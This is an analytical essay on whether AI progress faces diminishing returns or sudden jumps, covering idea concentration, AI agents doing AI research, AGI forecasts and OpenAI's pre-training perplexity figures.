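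The claim about exhaustion depends on a different count, which treats each noun as an "idea". A noun becomes active when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it dies after three years below that threshold. The share of new ideas rose after AlexNet and after the transformer, then declined each time. Each breakthrough also raised the ceiling that Lu and colleagues fitted to the number of active ideas. That number later fell below the ceiling, by a little after AlexNet and by much more after the transformer. Lu and colleagues see another decline beginning in the period since 2022, but say they need more years of data to be sure.

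New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary word in computer science long before 2017, so the transformer's central idea would not have counted as new, while the name of a minor product might have. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, which partly addresses this problem. The fitted ceilings are also weak evidence. The curve has six adjustable parameters, so it could fit most series as short as the one from AlexNet to the transformer, which has only about six yearly counts.

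Concentration may also be a sensible response to a breakthrough. The easy improvements in a new area can be worth more than a search elsewhere, and people who share methods can build on each other's work. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about what it leaves for a successor. They didn't measure whether AI systems improved, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster while attention was narrowing. Their data are good evidence that researchers' attention has narrowed, but weak evidence that ideas are running out.

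### Hardware, benchmarks and money

Even researchers who want to explore may have tools that work best with the established approach. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks won this lottery because graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at multiplying large matrices. Capsule networks may have been held back because they are a poor fit for existing hardware and software.

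Current chips can put a new method at a large disadvantage. Suppose the method needs a fifth as many operations as a transformer, but the chips carry out those operations ten times more slowly. Training will take twice as long, and the method will look worse in any comparison based on time or cost. This disadvantage grows as companies invest more in chips and software for transformers.

Benchmarks can also discourage new approaches. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) notes that peer review lets scientists weigh several qualities of a contribution, such as accuracy, theoretical significance and ease of explanation. A leaderboard ranks contributions only by score, and young approaches often score low. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* discusses how private companies, which have developed much of deep learning, may narrow the range of AI research.

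However, investors are now funding some alternatives. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes start-ups working on *world models*, which learn how actions change their surroundings, and on new forms of reinforcement learning. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, is building on a design called JEPA, which predicts a summary that leaves out unnecessary detail, whereas a language model predicts the next word. A robot using one version of JEPA learned to move unfamiliar objects on command.

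World models differ from language models in what they predict and often in how they learn, so it is reasonable to count them as a new region. But they are getting more attention, and Google DeepMind is developing them too. The funding is evidence that some people are still exploring, but it is weak evidence about whether their approaches will work. Transformer also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling up current models will soon stop working.

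### How AI systems search for better code

AI systems could explore approaches that people have no time to try. One of the best-known examples is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It searches for better programs by a process resembling evolution:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program to score the results.
2. The system selects some earlier programs from an archive and gives them to a language model, along with their scores.
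3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the archive if it is good enough or usefully different.
5. The process repeats, often thousands of times.

Keeping a varied archive helps the search avoid getting stuck on a local peak.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of the practical gains Google reported: a 23% speed-up in an important piece of code for training its language model Gemini, and a better way of scheduling jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

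These results include real discoveries, but people had already chosen the problems and could score each attempt automatically. AlphaEvolve would be much harder to use on a question such as which kind of architecture will matter in five years.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment with the training code of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together, reducing the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. Karpathy said he had missed them when working by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

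The public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible allows a comparison between ideas from humans and from AI systems. Cunningham and Shetty report that contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Humans contributed Muon, a new method of updating parameters, which reduced training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements that AI systems helped to find gave speed-ups of 1.2% and 0.9%. One used faster library functions, and the other combined two operations.

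The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, which arrived after people had already found many of the easier gains. People also relied heavily on refinement. A record that combined several known techniques was 32% faster than the one before, a bigger gain than Muon's. But Muon was useful well beyond the contest, and speed-up alone doesn't measure that.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Agents can reach only the low ones, but they pick them cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

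*λ* · e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H − *r*_A·*x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) · e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H),

where *λ* is the share within the agents' reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money:

| Amount spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
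|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 38% | 10% |
| $3 million | 57% | 26% |
| $10 million | 60% | 63% |
| $20 million | 60% | 86% |

Agents are far ahead at first but never get past 60%. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first $2.6 million on agents and everything after that on people. A more capable generation of agents would have a higher limit, so progress would speed up and then slow down again. If companies release new models often enough, overall progress may look smooth.

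Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in early 2026 could improve a leading algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the same agent again would add less, because it would mostly be looking for improvements it had already found.

The model leaves out the possibility that one discovery makes others easier. A person who finds a new architecture also makes many small improvements available for agents to find. Even if agents never discovered a new region themselves, they could shorten the time it takes a newly discovered one to overtake the old approach. Cunningham and Shetty themselves conjecture that agents are good at climbing small hills and worse at finding distant ones.

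### Agents with an open question

Testing that conjecture requires giving agents a problem without a simple score. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when the data given to a model differ from its training data.

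The original authors then graded the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to ordinary peer review, which is inconsistent. When two committees at a leading conference judged the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with little help from people. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

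The agents had ambitious ideas. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, and originality was the highest or joint highest-rated quality of each paper. But the agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Similarly, in the two-region example, a team that gives up after ten ideas usually misses the better approach.

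The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they needed to rethink the project.

This was a small study, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so the problem is less likely to be a fault in one system. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

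In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. This suggests that AI can do more than make small refinements to existing approaches, at least in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof, while an AI researcher may need an expensive training run to find out whether an unusual idea works. Jeannot still regards AI's ability to produce a new paradigm as unproven.

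### Whether AI use narrows the range of topics

AI could also change what researchers choose to study. In a 2026 study described by Castellacci and colleagues, Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, as research moved towards areas with plenty of data.

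The narrowing is modest, and productive scientists may simply be more likely to adopt AI. The study also provides only indirect evidence about machine learning, where researchers can often generate the data they need. But it illustrates how individuals can become more productive while the group explores less.

AI agents could have the same problem if they think alike. Castellacci and colleagues cite a comparison of leading models from four companies, which found correlations above 0.8 between pairs of models in the mistakes they made in chemistry and physics. A thousand agents that overlook the same ideas may explore fewer approaches than a few dozen people with different training. Reinforcement learning could add to the problem, since Cheng and colleagues found that it reduced the variety of strategies a model used.

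### The laboratories' figures and the feedback loop

AI companies publish their own measures of how much AI helps their research. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and that code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

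All of these figures are self-reported. Lines of code and compute measure activity more than discovery, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant to exploration, but an agent could make good decisions about experiments without ever trying a new approach.

If better AI speeds up AI research, progress could feed on itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this feedback as competing with diminishing returns, as researchers use up the easier improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model, this requires

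return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to keep the loop going, or roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that range, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

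This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If training efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would imply only about 2% to 4% per point over the same range. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

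METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This finding is compatible with the points above, because AI can make research faster without making each round of improvement larger than the last.

### What cheaper trials would favour

As trials become easier to run, researchers will probably refine existing approaches first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. Gains from improving only the easier parts can then level off. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing budget, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no computing at all, total efficiency would only double, and any further gains would have to come from the other process.

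People's time also limits how much AI can speed up research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the remaining 20% includes choosing what to investigate, the number of experiments could grow much faster than the number of new directions.

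But if ideas become easier to test, more approaches could also become worth exploring. Trying ten ideas in each of ten neglected approaches, as in the earlier example, is much more practical if an agent can implement an idea overnight. Agents could also write fast code for unusual operations, which would reduce the disadvantage new methods face because of the hardware lottery. Cunningham and Shetty describe an AI system that made a piece of chip code used in AlphaFold run more than 15% faster than the best human-written versions.

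Laboratories would have to ask AI systems to explore new approaches and give them enough computing power to do it. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing large models. If AI made that labour free and nothing else changed, each trial would still cost about two thirds as much as before. The saving would be smallest for methods whose advantages appear only at large scale, because testing those takes the most compute.

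## What experts expect and how earlier predictions fared

Laboratories have more reason to fund exploration if their leaders doubt that current methods will be enough. Researchers and executives disagree about whether these methods will suffice, and they usually express their views as forecasts about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI is commonly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

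### Who expects what

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, divides forecasters into scaling maximalists, paradigm-shift advocates and economic sceptics. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked and revised the text.

*Scaling maximalists* think that larger versions of today's systems, with AI helping the research, could reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They expect algorithms to improve too, but they think extra compute matters far more. They argue that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that there is no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. They also point to the wide range of abilities models have gained as they grew.

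Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". He expects models that are good at programming and research to help produce their successors. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would reach Nobel-level performance in several fields within one or two years.

*Paradigm-shift advocates* accept deep learning as a foundation but think AGI needs more than scale. Some expect targeted changes, such as a better way to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think current systems need too much data, fail too easily and do not understand cause and effect. They expect a more radical change, which might take until the 2050s or later.

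Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He now thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in the publication Transformer. On this view, laboratories still need scale, but also new ideas about how to use it.

Yann LeCun goes further and argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they have no model of the world, no senses and no ability to plan. Critics also often complain that current systems learn slowly. A writer in Transformer needed about 50 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving software has covered more than 200 million miles. But Waymo's software is not a language model, so the comparison is a criticism of deep learning in general. It doesn't favour LeCun's version of deep learning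 until his systems learn faster.

LeCun disagrees with the maximalists more about how to reach human-level AI than about when. In 2024 he said that it would take "several years if not a decade", but that it could take much longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, doubts that deep learning can reach human-level AI without major additions.

*Economic sceptics* think AI will take a long time to change the economy, whatever it can do in a laboratory. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to become more productive after they began adopting electricity. This view is compatible with either of the others and has little bearing on whether capabilities will jump.

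Much of the dispute between the first two groups is about whether scaling laws will continue to hold, and whether the abilities that scaling brings will produce general intelligence. LeCun could accept that the laws will hold and still expect language models to fall short of it. Evidence that a model predicts text better than its predecessor would therefore do little to change his mind.

The position of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is less clear. In early 2025 he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In March 2026 he bet that there was "another new architecture to find" that would be as large a gain as the transformer was over LSTMs. Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and treats it as an admission that scaling has failed.

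The quoted words do not rule out the current architecture eventually being enough, because a much better one could exist without being necessary. Even if Altman is right, the new architecture might not produce an obvious jump in performance at first, just as the transformer did not.

### What people mean by scaling

Some of the disagreement about scaling is over what the word means. Sara Hooker, who introduced the idea of the hardware lottery, sounds like one of scaling's strongest critics in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), where she says that scaling laws are broken, the transformer is dead and "just making the model bigger is done".

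Amodei says that pre-training still brings gains. Hooker disagrees, but her argument is mainly about cost. She allows that some gains may remain but says that nobody will make their model four times larger in the next year, though developers used to grow theirs by at least that much every year. She agrees with Amodei that reinforcement learning still gives good returns, and she thinks it gives much more per unit of compute than pre-training does. A forecaster who counted reinforcement learning as scaling could put the two on the same side.

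The latest panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, takes a similar position to Hooker, who was a member. Every five years, the project asks a group of experts to assess the field. Its third report, published on 10 November 2026, had a panel of 12 chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is now in short supply and compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

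The panel does not conclude that progress will slow. The last of its twelve main points, as listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, is that few people predicted where AI would be today and that, at the current pace, the next five years should be just as surprising. Stanford's other regular survey of the field, the AI Index, found earlier in 2026 that capability was "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The two reports are compatible if returns are diminishing in one direction while progress continues in others.

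### A projection for computer programs

Past predictions of a plateau are easier to judge when they specify what would stop improving. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests if developers spent more on computing and changed nothing else. The last two columns of the table follow from its estimates.

| Computing budget | Pass rate | Failure rate | Cut in failures per tenfold increase |
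|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% | – |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% | 21% |

CSET describes these returns as sharply diminishing, which is true per dollar, since the last ten percentage points cost $999 billion. But beyond $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, so the projection follows a steady scaling law and shows no approaching limit.

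The curve was already wrong as a forecast of the best pass rate when CSET published it. CSET notes that record rates exceeded even the rate projected for a trillion dollars of spending, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The curve may still be right about what spending alone would achieve, since nobody has spent a trillion dollars on an otherwise unchanged model to test it. CSET sensibly concluded that researchers' ingenuity can do more than a large investment.

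CSET also saw early signs that diminishing returns were reducing interest in ever-larger models. Hooker's remarks suggest that growth in model size did slow. Investment did not slow, however, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. That money also pays for running models, so it does not directly measure how much the companies expect from larger ones.

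### The pre-training slowdown of 2024

In late 2024, unnamed employees of leading laboratories told reporters that attempts to go well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* describes a conference that November where Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said that pre-training on huge amounts of internet text seemed to have "genuinely hit a wall", but that progress in AI had not. Later that day, Amodei said he had seen nothing to make him expect a slowdown.

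Two years later, OpenAI released figures that allow a partial check. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the *log-perplexity* of the company's models before any further training. Log-perplexity is another name for a language model's loss, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI measured this on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

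| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (equally likely tokens) | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's perplexity was little better than GPT-4's, although it came out almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

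Wang's narrow claim therefore holds up well for OpenAI, as does his view that progress would continue by other means. People who took the slowdown in pre-training as a sign that AI in general was levelling off were wrong, because reasoning models had begun to appear two months before he spoke. They could not have seen this progress in log-perplexity, since letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable without improving that score.

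The slowdown also ended. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as a little over five years at the old one, so a model released in November 2026 would be four to five years ahead of the earlier trend. That makes the change a trend break, not a ten-year jump.

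Hooker gave her interview in the month of the break, and the AI100 panel published its report 12 days before OpenAI released the data. Both may still be right about the cost of larger models, because OpenAI did not say how large its new ones are. But the figures are strong evidence against any claim that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Raschka (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and thinks pre-training continued to matter while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

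### Why the slowdown is hard to explain

OpenAI's figures show when pre-training stalled, but not whether the cause was a shortage of text, a shortage of chips or something else. Transformer cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs and that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of them. A run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would have needed about 800,000 GPUs for several months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so Josh You thought that using so many for a single run would have been irresponsible.

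If chips were the constraint, pre-training progress stalled over time but may not have stalled relative to the compute used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish the two. Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. He does not say how much came from compute alone.

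This is harder to work out because the irreducible loss is unknown. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible part. If it is 0.3, the same improvement removed only a quarter. With the scaling exponent from the Chinchilla study, which used different data, removing half would take about 70 times the compute and removing a quarter about six times. The same improvement could therefore be described as the result of a huge increase in compute along a known trend or of a fairly small one.

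Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a comparison that did not correct for this could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. A larger share of code in training could also improve these scores without making a model better at anything else. Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

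Both sides can also cite the reasoning models that kept progress going as evidence for their view. Marcus says his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field needed new architectures. He can see the need for reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning as confirmation, while a scaling maximalist can say that developers found one more thing to scale. If the essay's title was a forecast that deep learning would stop improving, it was wrong. No laboratory has tried scale alone, so the claim that it is insufficient has not been cleanly tested.

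### Predictions of fast success

Overconfident predictions are at least as old as the field. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, and *The New York Times* reported that such a machine would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". By 1971, most researchers had turned to hand-written rules, and a forecaster who dismissed neural networks then would have been right for about forty years. Neural networks can now do several of the things on that list, so the newspaper was partly right about the approach but wrong about how close it was.

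Recent predictions are often worded too loosely to be proved wrong. Amodei wrote that powerful AI *could* come as early as 2026, which would remain true if it came in 2040. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in March 2025, when it told the American government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That period had only just begun when OpenAI published its figures in November 2026. Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI but gave no date, and his later interest in a new architecture is at most weak evidence against that claim.

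Pachocki has now predicted something close to a jump. He says OpenAI's models had attempted open mathematical problems for more than a year before one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing important results in quick succession. He thinks the same could happen in research on pre-training as soon as 2027, because people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. One would expect such a jump if neglected areas of research still contain easy gains. He acknowledges, however, that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

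He also expects new abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. At its 2026 rate of progress, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five months. The date is therefore fairly easy to check, but he does not say which abilities will appear. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would emerge at the levels they did. It is easy to match a famous ability to each point on a curve in hindsight, and three or four such matches do not show that the next interval will bring another.

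### What surveys can show

Surveys reach beyond the few people whose opinions make the news. Forecasts of AGI have moved sharply towards earlier dates, as figures in Sarma and colleagues' review show:

| Forecasters and question | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
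| Metaculus, a forecasting website: AGI by its own criteria | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |

The same researchers put the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. This is strange, since such machines could presumably do every job. Even with a fixed definition, different wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years. A survey's exact date is therefore not very informative.

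The shift towards earlier dates is more informative, because it comes from comparing answers to similar questions. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between surveys, forecasting websites and models based on compute strengthens the evidence. But these methods are not very independent. Researchers and forecasters see the same new models and read each other's predictions, so one impressive release could shift all the forecasts at once. The surveyed researchers answered in 2023, before anyone had released a reasoning model.

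Experts have often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. The 2023 survey fits that pattern, since 2047 was 24 years away. The Metaculus forecast has moved from 50 years away to about seven, and a habit of always predicting a similar wait cannot explain that change. However, the Metaculus criteria for AGI are less demanding than most.

Experts also disagree widely with one another. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave a probability of around 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. An average would hide this disagreement. In an earlier project, experts and skilled general forecasters debated the dangers of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end.

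None of these questions is about how progress will happen. Someone who expects steady gains from larger models could answer 2047, and so could someone who expects two decades of stagnation followed by a breakthrough. Even if the median were accurate, we could not tell from it whether to expect diminishing returns or a jump.

Surveys of researchers may also overrepresent optimists, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it. The best-known commentators also have money or reputation at stake. Amodei and Altman sell large models, while LeCun and Hooker run companies developing alternatives. Marcus has argued publicly against scaling for years. When Wang said that pre-training had hit a wall, he was running a company that sold specialised training data, which developers would need more of if he was right.

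Investment is a weak substitute for independent opinion. Current investment far exceeds earlier spending on AI; the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom received only about $500 million over a decade. But the companies that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts too, and they may spend heavily because they fear that a rival will succeed first, even if they think success is unlikely.

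## How to forecast when both patterns are possible

Surveys are little help in predicting whether returns will diminish or progress will jump, so forecasters need to look at the methods themselves. Some measurements can suggest that a known approach has few gains left, or that a new one has many.

### Signs that a known direction is saturating

One sign that returns are diminishing faster than before is that equal gains in log-odds take ever larger multiples of compute. An increase in compute per gain is not enough to show this, because under any scaling law later gains take more compute than earlier ones. Suppose each extra unit of log-odds has taken ten times as much compute as the one before. That trend is steady, and a compute budget that grows exponentially can keep up with it. If the next unit takes 30 times as much as the one before, and the unit after that takes 100 times as much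 again, returns are falling faster than the old trend predicted.

Scores on a test may level off because of errors in its answer key rather than a limit of the method. A plateau is therefore more convincing evidence of diminishing returns if it appears on several unrelated tests.

An error close to its irreducible level would be more direct evidence, but researchers have to estimate that level by fitting a curve. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, then 2.70 with ten times the compute and 2.49 with a hundred times. The second fall is 70% as large as the first, and if each later fall is also 70% of the one before, the loss will level off at 2.00. If the last measurement were 2.51 instead, the same calculation would give a floor of 2.18, and if it were 2.47, the floor would be 1.71. A measurement error of less than 1% can therefore change the estimated room for improvement from 0.49 to 0.33 or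 0.76. A different method or better data can also lower the floor itself.

A research direction may be maturing if its refinements only multiply efficiency by a constant. Researchers can check this by adding a refinement to models of several sizes. If the refinement halves the compute needed at every size, it shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper.

This is a weak sign, because constant factors multiply. Twelve refinements that each make training 1.2 times as efficient together make it about nine times as efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. Citing earlier research, it attributes this more to many small changes than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that a few breakthroughs contributed more. If Genewein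 and colleagues are right, a field can make a lot of progress through refinements alone.

### Signs of a productive new region

One sign that a new method may overtake an older one is a steeper scaling curve in small runs, even if the new method is still behind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that in image recognition, transformers beat convolutional networks only when trained on far more than ImageNet's one million images.

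The slope measured in small runs is a poor guide to when a new method will overtake an established one. Suppose the established method has a scaling exponent of 0.05. The new one starts with a reducible loss 50% higher, but its exponent, estimated from small runs, is 0.08. The curves cross at about 740,000 times the compute of the smallest run. If the new method's true exponent is 0.09, they cross at about 25,000 times, and if it is 0.07, at about 640 million times. Researchers may also have tuned their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. A steeper slope therefore justifies funding a run ten or a hundred times larger, but does not yet justify forecasting success.

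Gains on tasks that have little in common suggest that a method has improved something general. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted well for language models' scores on eight common benchmarks. The main factor rose smoothly with compute. A method that raised this factor more than expected for the compute used would be a better candidate for a general improvement than one that set a record on a single test.

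But tests that look unrelated may share a format, or their answers may have leaked into the training data. A productive method can also start out narrow. AlexNet only classified photographs, so anyone who insisted on broad gains would have dismissed it in 2012. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most evidence on the benefits of reasoning techniques still came from mathematics and programming.

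A third sign is that performance improves with a resource that developers had not been scaling. Reasoning models are the main recent example. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving a model more compute when it answers can, to some degree, expand its abilities without making it larger.

A neglected resource can be cheap to expand at first, as with reinforcement learning. If it takes up 1% of a developer's budget, using ten times as much raises total spending by only 9%. Using a hundred times as much roughly doubles total spending, and using a thousand times as much multiplies it by about eleven. Progress may seem explosive during the first two tenfold increases and then slow to the pace at which the whole budget grows.

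All of these tests are more reliable when researchers write down their predictions before they train the larger model, because it is too easy to find a curve that fits once the results are known.

### Why Google DeepMind expects approximate continuity

Someone who has to plan before the tests give clear answers needs a default assumption. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) uses one called "approximate continuity", under which progress is smooth relative to inputs but not necessarily over time. Its first author, Rohin Shah, disputed many of Sempere's historical jumps.

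The assumption allows for sudden improvements if they are rare enough for developers to deal with, are confined to narrow abilities, and do not take a model from useless to reliable at a task in one step. Shah and his co-authors think that a model with one suddenly improved skill would usually lack other skills it needed to cause severe harm.

Some argue that a heavily funded field divides into many partly independent problems, so a jump in one has little effect on overall progress. Suppose overall progress is the average of progress on 100 independent problems, and yearly progress on each typically varies by as much as its own average. Overall progress then varies by only about 10%. Averaging smooths progress less when the problems share ideas. The transformer, for example, spread from translation to images and proteins.

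Bottlenecks can limit the effect of a jump in one ability. If a job has three steps and an AI system succeeds at each half the time, it completes the whole job 12.5% of the time. Perfecting one step raises that only to 25%. But when only one bottleneck remains, removing it can produce a jump in the whole job. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at two steps and 5% at the third completes about 5% of jobs. Raising the third step to 99% brings the total to 97%.

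Shah and his co-authors also point out that large jumps are rare in AI Impacts' historical cases and that combined benchmark scores are predictable. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute the model required. Owen extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is a loose standard of predictability, since a forecast of 50% would meet it even if the result were 30% or 70%.

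On individual tasks, they found only a few cases of a model going from chance to over 90% in one step. In both of their examples, compute had grown about tenfold or more. They acknowledge that smoother measures may be easy to choose only in hindsight.

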